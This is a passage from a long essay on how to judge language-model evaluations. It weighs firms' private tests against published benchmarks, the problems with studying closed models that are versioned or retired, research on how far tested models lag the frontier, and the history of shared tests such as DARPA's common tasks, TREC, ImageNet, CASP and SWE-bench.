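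The firm then runs each candidate several times, using the prompt and software it will use in practice. Running three models five times on each of 50 invoices produces 750 outputs. The firm should save these outputs and record, for each model, the cost and the number of invoices that pass every time. Willison's testing tool, smevals, runs models and grades their outputs in separate steps, so a firm that finds a mistake in its pass rule can regrade the saved outputs without paying for new ones.

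Someone should check the grading before anyone trusts the scores. A short program can check totals and dates, but grading a letter to a supplier requires either a clerk or an AI judge whose marks the firm has compared with a clerk's. Staff should also read the failed answers. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is usually broken. In one public benchmark, some tests checked for a file in a location that the instructions never specified.

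Finally, the firm reruns the test whenever a new model appears or the firm changes its prompt. Invoices that every model processes correctly still help show that an update has not broken anything, but the firm should keep adding harder ones. With fifty invoices, the firm can detect a large difference between models but will often miss a small one.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

The argument has a weak form, that practitioners should run their own tests as well as read published ones, and a strong form, that only their own tests are worth reading.

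Most people who advise private testing make the weak claim. Reiter wants better public benchmarks, though in 2026 he raised a separate objection to academic comparisons of commercial models. Raykar tells readers to examine a benchmark's contents and methods before building their own. Yang wants programmers to publish their personal tests and create a "Wikipedia of Coding Benchmarks". Carlini says academic benchmarks matter for measuring general ability, which his own benchmark does not try to measure. In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Mollick advises companies to test models on their own work several times a year, but he also thinks benchmarks, taken together, track a real improvement in ability.

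Others distrust leaderboards and want to repair them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) complains that companies buy tools because of scores that don't justify the purchase. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a prominent coding benchmark, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including checks for leaked questions.

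Some statements sound like the strong claim but are narrower. Bhayani calls a custom benchmark "the only way to know for sure", which still allows public scores to count as weaker evidence. Von Csefalvay subtitles his essay "the only benchmark that matters", but concedes that a badly made custom test can be worse than a generic one.

Mastykarz comes closer in *Language model benchmarks only tell half a story*, calling a standard benchmark useless to anyone whose use doesn't match its criteria. Wang comes closest, arguing that evaluation is now part of the product, that a company cannot outsource its product, and that private tests are a competitive asset. He mainly criticizes companies that sell evaluation software, and he does not discuss universities or government institutes. He also relies heavily on whether users come back, which is a poor measure of whether a medical summary was correct.

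The strong claim is true only if several other things are:

- The practitioner can test every model worth considering. Ruder, in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, advises people to run their own tests but says very few have the means to compare many models thoroughly. Seven of the 19 people in the interviews by van der Maden and colleagues used public benchmarks or leaderboards to choose which models to try. One of them was the person who had called the broad suites nearly useless.
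- The private test covers every fault that matters, including rare errors, security holes and harm to people outside the firm.
- The practitioner can build a sound test without help from published work. Yang adapted Carlini's public code, and von Csefalvay recommends YourBench, a published tool that generates tests from a user's own documents.
- Published results almost never improve a decision. If reading a study takes an hour that costs $100, and avoiding a bad choice saves $20,000, the study is worth reading if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing that choice.

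A firm may come close to meeting these conditions if it sorts simple support requests, can correct mistakes cheaply and has only three models to choose from. A hospital would find them much harder to meet.

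## The objection that academic studies of commercial models cannot be repeated and go out of date

Some researchers distrust outside studies of closed models. They argue that when a university tests such a model, nobody can properly repeat the experiment, and that the developer has often replaced the model by the time the paper appears. A hospital could read the paper carefully and still learn little about the model it is about to buy, even if the benchmark resembled its own work.

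The two complaints apply to different studies. Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can repeat a study of it years later, though by then the model will be old. A group that tests a closed model on its release day gets a current result, but others may be unable to repeat the test a year later.

### Warnings from 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with almost no technical detail. Researchers who build language software worried that reviewers would expect them to compare their systems with it. A month later, Rogers (2023) argued in *closed ai models make bad baselines* that reviewers should not insist on this. She proposed that reviewers could require a baseline, an existing system that a new one is supposed to beat, only if people can download the model and its makers have published enough for others to reproduce it.

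Suppose a student's translation system beats GPT-4 by two points. The student wants to credit a new method, but GPT-4 might use the same method, differ greatly in size, or have seen the test sentences during training. Without those details, nobody can tell what caused the difference. Rogers accepted a closed model's score only as proof that some undisclosed mix of methods and data can reach that level.

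She also feared that tests of closed models would spoil later tests. A developer can use a published list of failures to correct those particular answers, perhaps without fixing the underlying fault. Yet she called independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary". She recommended studying how people use them, for instance whether they check a chatbot's answers and whether it works equally well for different groups. Problems found this way are harder for a developer to fix than a single bad answer.

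Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, collected 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first ten months after ChatGPT's release, and kept the 212 that properly evaluated the models. In 90 of these, the researchers had put their test material through ChatGPT's website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on it. OpenAI received about 4.7 million test items from 263 datasets. This total may be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that researchers had used a whole dataset unless they reported otherwise. It also counts every item OpenAI was allowed to train on, and the company may not have trained on all of them.

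The survey also found ordinary faults of method. Only 62 of the 212 papers reported which version of the model they had tested. 101 papers made no comparison with an open model or an older technique. Another 88 compared systems on different samples, often testing ChatGPT on 10 to 50 questions and the other systems on the whole benchmark. The remaining 23 papers made a like-for-like comparison.

Researchers could correct most of this without help from developers, and have partly done so. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 medical publications from January 2023 to June 2026. Among those that named a model, the share giving a version, an access date or a similar detail rose from 38.4% in 2023 to 73.5% in 2026.

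### Three obstacles to learning from a closed model

Better reporting does not remove every difficulty. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three that come with closed models themselves.

Michaelov and colleagues call the first of these the versioning problem. A test result applies to later use only if the model stays the same, and developers keep changing their models, sometimes without announcing it. A single name can also cover several models, as when OpenAI sold three versions of GPT-4o. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which results differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same model.

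Developers also withdraw models altogether. When OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue Codex, its model for writing code, nearly a hundred papers had used the model, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

Private tests can also go out of date when a model changes. If OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the marks that clinicians in Groningen gave to 292 summaries would apply to a version the hospital no longer had. But the hospital could repeat its test on the new version. It only needs to know whether the current version is good enough, whereas a scientist wants a finding that others can confirm.

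The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of telling which part of a product produced its behaviour. A closed product may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software. If it adds up a column of figures correctly, the language model may have done the sum or passed it to a calculator. A researcher therefore cannot draw conclusions about language models from the product's answers. This matters less to a buyer, and Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers could compare complete commercial products if developers solved the versioning problem. Such a comparison would not explain why one product did better than another.

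The third difficulty is information restriction. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, but a closed product usually shows only the final text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something else. A researcher can test whether a model's text is consistent with the physical world by checking whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The text alone may not show this, because the model's most probable word may be neither.

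The same restriction matters in medicine, where a doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis wants to know how confident the model is. Most methods of estimating this need the probabilities the model calculated. The doctor could ask the model to state its confidence, but the number it writes may not match those probabilities. Some developers supply probabilities for the text a model produces, but not for every alternative.

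Michaelov and colleagues set out which conclusions each kind of model can support:

| Researcher's aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure what a model does | Only in principle; versioning stands in the way | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle; versioning and credit assignment stand in the way | Yes |
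| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle; all three problems stand in the way | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's inner workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

The top row covers existence proofs. If a commercial assistant reveals one patient's details to another, a single well-documented case proves that this can happen, whatever the developer changes afterwards. A hospital cannot learn from that case how often to expect it. The second row covers work such as mathematical proofs, which a reader can check without knowing anything about the model that wrote them.

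Michaelov and colleagues set a strict standard for the middle rows. They want developers to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give assurances that they have done so. The researchers know of no developer that does all of this. A dated version that stays available for a year would still give another laboratory time to repeat an important study, so the versioning problem is a matter of degree.

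Their main advice is to use open-weight models wherever possible. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) show what researchers gain from this in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, which compares 258 papers that needed a model's weights (its trained parameters) with 137 that used closed models. Researchers using closed models almost always just sent prompts and read the replies. Those with the weights could also retrain a model on new material, compress it, merge it with another or examine its internal calculations. Five of the eight kinds of use that Miller and colleagues identified were impossible without the weights.

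But most of the open models in that sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, which made them smaller than the leading closed models. A hospital that uses software built on a closed model needs to know about that model. It can use a repeatable study of a smaller open model to decide what to look for, but not to predict how its own software will perform.

### How far the tested models trail

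Even a repeatable study can describe a model that few people still use. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work, for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. Using a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, they selected 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The subjects included medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

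To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated

gap = index of the best model publicly available at the time of the test − index of the best model in the paper.

Across the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median gap between the models tested and the best model then available was 10.45 points on Epoch's index. The best available model's score rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of the period, so the typical paper tested a model about ten months behind. The median gap was 12.63 points in education and 3.09 in scientific reasoning. About one paper in six tested the best model then available.

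The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, about a third as fast as the best models improved. Researchers were therefore moving to better models, but too slowly to keep up. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the most common main model in papers from early 2026.

*Frontier Lag* divides the problem into three parts:

- **Temporal lag.** The researchers tested a model that newer ones had already overtaken.
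- **Tier lag.** They tested a cheaper or weaker model when its developer already offered a stronger one of about the same age, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o.
- **Configuration underspecification.** They did not report settings that affect the result, such as whether the model could use tools or reason at length before answering.

For tier lag, Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers in which the tested model had a stronger sibling released within 90 days of it. The median difference was 12.63 points, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, the pair falls outside the limit and the median drops to 8.54.

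### Missing settings and how their effects multiply

Evaluators use the term elicitation gap for the difference between what a model can do with good prompts, tools and settings and what it does in a simple test. Apollo Research and METR, two groups that test advanced models, and Britain's AI Security Institute have described it. *Frontier Lag* extends the idea to published research, where readers also need to know which model and settings produced a score.

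Papers rarely give enough detail for others to repeat the study. Of 1,044 abstracts about models that can reason before answering, 2.2% made clear whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Among the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read, 21.2% did. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers gave every setting that applied to the model they tested.

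Several small handicaps can add up to a large one. Suppose nine choices each leave a model with a fraction g of the performance it would otherwise have. If the effects are independent, the model keeps

g₁ × g₂ × … × g₉

of its full performance. Nine choices that each preserve 95% leave 63%, and nine that each preserve 90% leave 39%. No single choice looks serious, yet the test misses most of what the model can do.

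Gringras and Salahshoor apply this to SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI retired in February 2026. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and work through nine downgrades that reduce it to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps use measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model. The other six are estimates from related comparisons. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since extra computing time can sometimes make up for a missing tool. The example shows how losses could multiply, but nobody has measured how large the loss is in a typical paper.

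### From one model to "AI"

A test of an old model does little harm if the reader knows which model it was. The test becomes misleading when researchers evaluate GPT-4o mini without tools and conclude in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A journalist may shorten this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a hospital manager may then reject a product the researchers did not test.

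Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models as a class, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. They used a language model to classify the abstracts and corrected the 52.5% estimate for its errors using 231 papers that two people had also labelled. The estimate would be 50.2% using one person's labels and 58.6% using the other's.

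Some of these general claims may be reasonable. A paper that finds the same fault in ten leading models has better grounds for writing about "language models" than one that tested a single cheap model, but the classification groups them together.

The three weaknesses occur together less often than their separate rates might suggest. In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers tested a model at least 12 points behind the best, did little elicitation or did not report it, and made a general claim about AI without a human comparison. The share rises to 36.8% if the third weakness requires only a general claim or a missing human comparison, rather than both.

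### How firm the figures are

The headline gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that stated a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress.

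Authors who report their dates may be more careful in general and choose newer models. Or 180 days may be too short. If Gringras and Salahshoor assume a full year instead, the median for the whole collection drops to 3.83, close to the figure for the dated papers. This suggests many researchers may have tested fairly current models and then waited a long time to publish.

The model is just as old when readers see the paper, whether the researchers chose an old one or the journal was slow to publish. Gringras and Salahshoor find a median gap of 14.84 points when they count undated tests as if they had happened on the day of publication. That is roughly how far the tested models trailed the best ones when readers first saw the results, or about fourteen months of progress.

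How the main analysis treats the name "ChatGPT" also affects the result. In 2025, 810 papers appeared to have GPT-3.5 or something older as their best model, but only 174 named such a model. Most of the others wrote "ChatGPT" without a version, which the main analysis counts as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Assigning a version based on the paper's date instead lowers the overall median from 10.45 to 9.01, so the problem is slightly smaller but remains.

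Gringras and Salahshoor stress that distance from the frontier "is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any of the studies on newer models, so they do not know how many conclusions would change. Some faults may persist in every model released since. Critics of academic research might expect papers with negative conclusions to test older models than papers with positive ones, but Gringras and Salahshoor found no reliable difference. An out-of-date paper may just as easily report that an old model does well at something its successor does worse.

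### Why careful medical studies can be the oldest

In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured the time from the release of the newest model a study named to the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. The median was about three months for preprints, which are posted before journal review, and 21 months for randomised trials, which give the strongest evidence about patient care.

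Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' lag to the choice of model rather than to slow research. Of the trials, 62% involved a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving updates, trials were no further behind than other work.

This does not rule out slow research as a cause. A trial that began with a current model in 2023 could easily be in the discontinued group by its publication in 2025. The method also seems to date a study by the latest release in the model family the study names, which would make a slow trial of an early GPT-4 look current. The comparison included only 22 trials of families still receiving updates, so both causes remain plausible.

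Their suggested remedy is useful under either explanation. A trial can treat the model as a replaceable part and study the whole arrangement, including how clinicians check the model's output. The researchers could also commit at the start to using the newest model available and adapting as new ones appear. The results would be harder to interpret if the model changed halfway through, but more relevant to a hospital that will keep updating its software.

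### Testing earlier and reporting more

An outside group can avoid most of the delay by testing a model when it comes out and posting the results online. *Frontier Lag* depends on such work. It measures how far each paper had fallen behind using an index from Epoch AI, which runs some evaluations of its own and gathers others from independent leaderboards. The complaint about age is therefore an objection to slow publication more than to independent evaluation. Early testing does not solve the versioning problem, though, because the developer can still change or withdraw the model the following month.

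For papers that take longer, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items called VERSIO-AI. It covers, among other things, the exact version, the dates of the test, the tools and prompts, the number of runs and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review unless it meets three requirements:

- It gives the exact version of the model.
- It makes clear whether its claim concerns the best models, the models people commonly use or one particular tier, and the claim fits the model tested.
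- It reports whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that this would add about two sentences to most papers. The separate document that specifies the checklist has a different rule, which would have journals reject papers that omit the version or the test date. They have not yet reconciled the two rules. The test date should be required, because without it a reader cannot tell how far behind the model was when the researchers tested it.

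Reporting rules help only if journals enforce them. Standards for medical trials of AI already require trials to state the model's version, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify it. The best models can also be expensive to test at length. *Frontier Lag* suggests that research funders pay for access so that university groups don't have to settle for free ones.

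### Findings that outlast a model

Ehud Reiter wants better public benchmarks, but he thinks most score comparisons in research papers waste the reader's time. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, he asks why anyone should care whether an obsolete version of GPT beat an obsolete version of Gemini, since the newer versions may rank in the opposite order. He also doubts the value of papers showing that one prompt beats another, because the advantage may disappear with the next model.

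He finds the highest score in a group more useful, because it shows how close a task is to being solved. If the best of several old models already summarises short letters almost perfectly, a hospital can expect good performance on that task to be achievable. It would still have to check that the test was sound and that the models had not been trained on the questions.

Reiter is most interested in failures that several models share, because these may reflect a limit of the technology rather than one company's mistake. His example is a trial of medical advice in which all three models did much better when they received the case directly than when members of the public described it to them. Newer models may have improved, but he wants experimental evidence before anyone assumes so. A hospital should be just as cautious when a salesman dismisses a known fault because the study used last year's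 model.

Shared failures can also fade. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which predates ChatGPT, warned that the limitations of older systems do not straightforwardly apply to newer ones. In one of its examples, a strong system from 2017 scored 81 on the ordinary questions in SQuAD, a reading test, and 39 on a version designed to mislead it. By 2019 another system scored 89 and 69. The weakness remained, but the drop had shrunk from 42 points to 20. Someone who relied on the 2017 result would still have had good reason to test for the weakness, but would have overestimated its size.

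Studies of the people who use a model may stay relevant longer than the model's scores, because people change more slowly than software. If clinicians tend to approve a fluent summary without opening the patient's notes, a better model will not necessarily break the habit and might strengthen it, because clinicians who find fewer errors have less reason to look. Michaelov and colleagues consider research on users a good reason to study closed products, which hundreds of millions of people use.

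A published method can also remain useful after its results go out of date. The hospital in Groningen has little use for an old table that ranks GPT-3.5 against GPT-4. But to test the model it is considering now, it can use the categories of error from the same paper, or a program such as the one Lin and colleagues released for finding omitted facts. This saves the hospital some of the work of designing a test.

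## Whether shared evaluation has driven progress

Supporters of independent evaluation often argue that speech recognition, web search, computer vision and protein science advanced because researchers tested their systems on the same problems and published the results. If they are right, shared tests benefit even practitioners who read no published scores, because those tests improved the products available to them.

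### Speech and translation before shared tests

In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, advised the US government that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and had no foreseeable prospect of becoming useful. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He compared its researchers to mad inventors who built one system after another without learning anything definite. The government largely stopped funding machine translation for more than a decade, and Bell Labs suspended its work on speech recognition.

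The drought had other causes besides Pierce. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), began a large speech project in 1971 despite his objections. Frederick Jelinek, who led a rival group at IBM, recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that ARPA declared the project a success because it "met its goals", but he thought the task was easy. His group measured difficulty by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a system must choose between at each point. By his account, the perplexity was about 2 for ARPA's sentences and about 7 for IBM's first task.

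DARPA then funded little speech research until the mid-1980s. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a similar collapse in research on written language. At the end of each grant, researchers declared the problem solved and asked for money to attack a harder one. This worked during a boom but could not last, because many of the problems were still unsolved.

Buyers of speech recognisers also had little information for comparing products. George Doddington, an engineer at Texas Instruments, bought several commercial machines and tested them all on his own recordings. His employer regarded the results as proprietary, but he published them anyway in *Speech recognition* (Doddington and Schalk, 1981). He had tested on his own terms, but publishing the results gave other buyers a comparison that no manufacturer had offered. Texas Instruments also worked on speech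 technology, so he was not a disinterested outsider.

In 1985 David Pallett, who worked on speech tests at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), thought nobody could yet design a test that fully described a speech recogniser's performance. He thought testers could still learn something useful if they used widely available recordings, followed procedures similar to other people's and documented what they did. He objected that a poorly documented test on recordings nobody else could obtain gave others little objective information. That objection does not apply to a hospital that only wants to know how a model handles its own patients' notes.

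### The common task method

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by building his programme around evaluation. Church and Hestness believe that no other kind of programme could have won money in America at the time. His approach became known as the common task method, and in its mature form it works like this:

1. The sponsor and the researchers agree on a task and a measure of success.
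2. Every team receives the same training data.
3. A neutral body, usually NIST, holds back separate data for the test.
4. On a fixed date, each team receives the test material without the answers, runs its system and returns the output.
5. The neutral body scores every team's output with the same published software.
6. The teams meet, compare scores and explain how their systems work.
7. The sponsor repeats the exercise with fresh data, and sets a harder task once scores are high.

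Speech researchers usually score a system by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. Suppose someone asks, "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" and the system prints "How many chips were in the Galveston May". It has made one substitution, one deletion and one insertion in eight words, so its error rate is 37.5%.

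Even calculating an error rate requires shared rules. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) specified that "Hong-Kong" counted as one word and "Bering Strait" as two. Without such rules, two laboratories could calculate different error rates from identical output.

Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN entered the March 1987 test, in which their systems had to recognise questions about naval ships. The Bureau chose 100 recorded sentences from ten speakers for systems meant to work with any voice, and another 100 from four speakers for systems that first learned a particular voice. Three people also visited each laboratory to read 30 sentences aloud. Two of them were to wait for the system to recognise each sentence before reading the next, but the systems got through only three to five sentences in half an hour.

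This early test fell well short of the ideal. BBN had written the 2,200 sentences from which the Bureau drew the test, and both teams had the complete list, so some of their grammars fitted the test sentences in advance. The teams also scored themselves with their own software, then sent their data to the Bureau for further analysis. Pallett banned them from tuning their systems on the test recordings but let them try different grammars and designs. He warned that reusing the test material so extensively amounted to training on the test, which evaluators of language models now call contamination.

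Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania who took part in DARPA's programmes, has said that the method was unpopular at first. People who shared Pierce's view thought measurement could not rescue a hopeless project. Many researchers resented being told exactly what to do and then being tested on it repeatedly, and one compared it to being back in first grade.

Liberman thinks the method worked for three reasons. It made funding possible, because a sponsor could see whether a system had improved instead of trusting the people who built it. It also changed researchers' daily work. The scoring program was public and automatic, so a team could change its system, run the program and keep the change if the score rose. People who had objected to official tests twice a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Finally, teams that used the same data and measure could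 understand and copy each other's methods, and some groups took part without any funding.

The abstract for a 2011 talk at AAAS, the American scientific society, gives a similar account, in which DARPA's common tasks began as a protection against fraud and turned out to be most valuable for helping researchers communicate and newcomers enter the field.

Evaluation spread quickly in computational linguistics. Church and Hestness recall that few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, and that nearly all did a decade later. They also remember reviewers favouring papers by people who shared the reviewers' school of thought. A good score on a shared test helped researchers with unfashionable approaches get their papers accepted despite this bias.

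### What TREC did for search

NIST began its annual TREC tests of search systems in 1992. Each participant runs the same queries on the same documents and returns a ranked list for each query. NIST's assessors then judge which of the returned documents are relevant. The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents. Earlier public collections had at most about 12,000, too few to show how a system would perform on a real archive.

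*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) cites a study that ran successive versions of the competing systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. The documents and queries stayed the same, so an easier test cannot explain the gain. According to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 25th Anniversary Symposium*, most commercial search engines now use technology that first appeared at TREC, but this claim comes from an anniversary speech by the organiser, which is weak evidence.

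In a study commissioned by NIST, Rowe and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RTI International, estimated that each dollar spent on TREC brought researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. They put total costs at $15.9 million, after adjusting for inflation and discounting future sums by 7% a year. The lower ratio is based on $53.3 million in benefits to the organisations they surveyed. The higher one is based on $80.7 million, a total they reached by extrapolating to organisations that did not answer.

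Rowe and colleagues also asked researchers how much web search had improved. On average, the researchers estimated that a person could find what they wanted about 2.15 times as fast in 2009 as in 1999, and attributed 32% of the improvement to TREC. By these estimates, a search that took 60 seconds in 1999 would have taken 28 seconds in 2009, and TREC accounted for about 10 of the 32 seconds saved. Rowe and colleagues calculate that without TREC, American internet users would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching over the decade.

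All these estimates of TREC's benefits come from a survey. RTI received 404 responses and based its American estimates on the 93 from the United States, of which 61 came from universities and research laboratories and 28 from companies. Of the 93, 91 had used TREC's test collections and 77 had attended its workshops. To value the programme, RTI asked people what its resources were worth to them, a technique called contingent valuation. Their answers may be too high, because nobody had to pay the sum they named and researchers who relied on TREC had reason to favour it. The $3.35 and $5.07 could also be too low, since they leave out the time saved by people using search engines. The 32% is an average of researchers' opinions, and nobody has measured what search would have been like without TREC.

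Remarks by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, give a reason to doubt the 32% figure. He praised TREC for reviving research on search, but told RTI that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies. The figure credits TREC with about a third of the companies' progress from 1999 to 2009, and they had outgrown its tests for most of that time. Some of TREC's contribution may still have come from older methods that companies adopted late.

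In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected results from search papers published between 1998 and 2008. Many of the papers reported significant improvements on TREC's standard search task, but the best scores did not rise overall. According to Lin (2018), a fuller version of the work, *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009), attributed much of this to weak baselines.

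Suppose the best known system scores 0.30 on a test collection. A researcher adds a new technique to an ordinary system and raises its score from 0.22 to 0.26. The paper can truthfully report an 18% improvement, even though the new system is still worse than the best one. If fifty researchers do the same, they publish fifty improvements without raising the best score above 0.30. Lin suspected that papers on neural networks for search repeated this pattern a decade later.

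Faster computers and a respected public test were not enough to produce progress on the standard TREC task in those years. Web search may still have improved a great deal, since companies could use links between pages, records of what people clicked and far larger collections of documents.

TREC's evaluation methods may have lasted longer than its scores. Of the 93 Americans in RTI's survey, 66 had used those methods on other collections of documents. A company that tests search on its own files can use a published method for judging relevance.

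### ImageNet and the return of neural networks

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues, then at Princeton, released ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that soon grew to millions. In an annual contest that began in 2010, programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled images, and the organisers kept the labels of the test images secret. A program could make five guesses for each image and was wrong only if all five missed.

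In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with about 60 million parameters, in the ImageNet image recognition competition. Its error rate on the 100,000 test images was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next team. Most researchers in computer vision had considered such networks a minor approach, but most of the leading entrants used them the following year. By 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%.

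Researchers had been training networks like AlexNet since the 1980s, long before the ImageNet contest. Training AlexNet also required two powerful graphics chips running for five or six days, and far more labelled pictures than earlier groups had. ImageNet supplied the pictures as well as the test. Some of the credit given to shared evaluation therefore belongs to shared training data, which would have been useful even without a contest.

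But the contest probably made other researchers change their minds sooner. They could easily have dismissed a Toronto paper that reported a low error rate on Toronto's own photographs, but it was much harder to ignore a lead of nearly 11 percentage points over every competitor on test images whose labels no entrant had seen.

### Blind tests of protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape. Working out a single shape by experiment can take years, so biologists have long wanted to predict shapes from the amino acid sequence. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, a contest held every two years, to find out how well anyone could do this.

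CASP's organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Contestants receive only the sequences. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made each prediction. Contamination is very unlikely because the answers are not public when contestants make their predictions.

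The main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 60% within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 82.5. Moult considers about 90 comparable to an experimental result.

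Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2018. Its redesigned successor, AlphaFold 2, achieved a median score of 92.4 in 2020, a result so good that the organisers worried about cheating, Science reported. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore tested the system on a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for ten years. With AlphaFold's prediction, the laboratory solved it almost at once.

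Most of what AlphaFold needed came from outside CASP. DeepMind had its own money and computers, and trained the system on structures that biologists had been depositing in a public database since the 1970s. CASP had run the same kind of contest for more than two decades before AlphaFold, with much slower progress on the hardest proteins. Its clearest contribution was to establish that the 2020 result was real. If DeepMind had announced the same score on proteins it had chosen itself, biologists would have had to spend months checking it.

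### SWE-bench

A recent university test had a similar influence on software. In October 2023 researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago published SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a project's code and a description of a reported problem, and the model has to change the code to fix it. A program then runs tests that failed before the human programmers fixed the problem and passed afterwards, along with tests that should pass both before and after the fix.

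The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. Most coding benchmarks at the time tested models on short, self-contained functions, so these results showed developers a large gap between what their models could do and what working programmers needed. In spring 2024 the Princeton group released SWE-agent, free software that gave a model better tools for searching and editing files. GPT-4 solved about 12.5% of the tasks with it.

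Companies soon adopted the test. In August 2024 OpenAI, working with the test's creators, released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers had checked and judged to be fair. GPT-4o solved 166 of these (33.2%) with the best software then available. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved 404 (80.8%). That is a large improvement, though the rise from 1.96% to 80.8% exaggerates it, because the 1.96% score came from the original version, which contains a different set of tasks.

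OpenAI retired the benchmark that month, after finding that some of the tasks models kept failing had faulty tests. It also found signs that leading models had seen some of the solutions during training. The benchmark had started in a university and had been a target for the whole industry for about two years.

Nobody knows how much slower progress would have been without a shared test. Companies could already charge for models that wrote code, so they would have worked on the problem anyway and probably built similar tests in private. SWE-bench gave them a common target earlier than they might have agreed on one, and SWE-agent gave everyone a working example of a coding agent. Developers mostly ran the tests themselves, with different software around their models, so their scores are a better guide to the general trend than to small differences between companies.

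### Other causes of the same progress

Data and computing power also grew throughout this history, as even people who credit shared tests acknowledge. In a 2020 AI Magazine article on 40 years of DARPA's work in speech and language, Liberman and Wayne attribute progress to clear numerical goals, long-term funding and the common task method, along with larger collections of data and rapidly increasing computing power. We cannot observe how the field would have progressed in the 1990s with the same computers but without shared tests.

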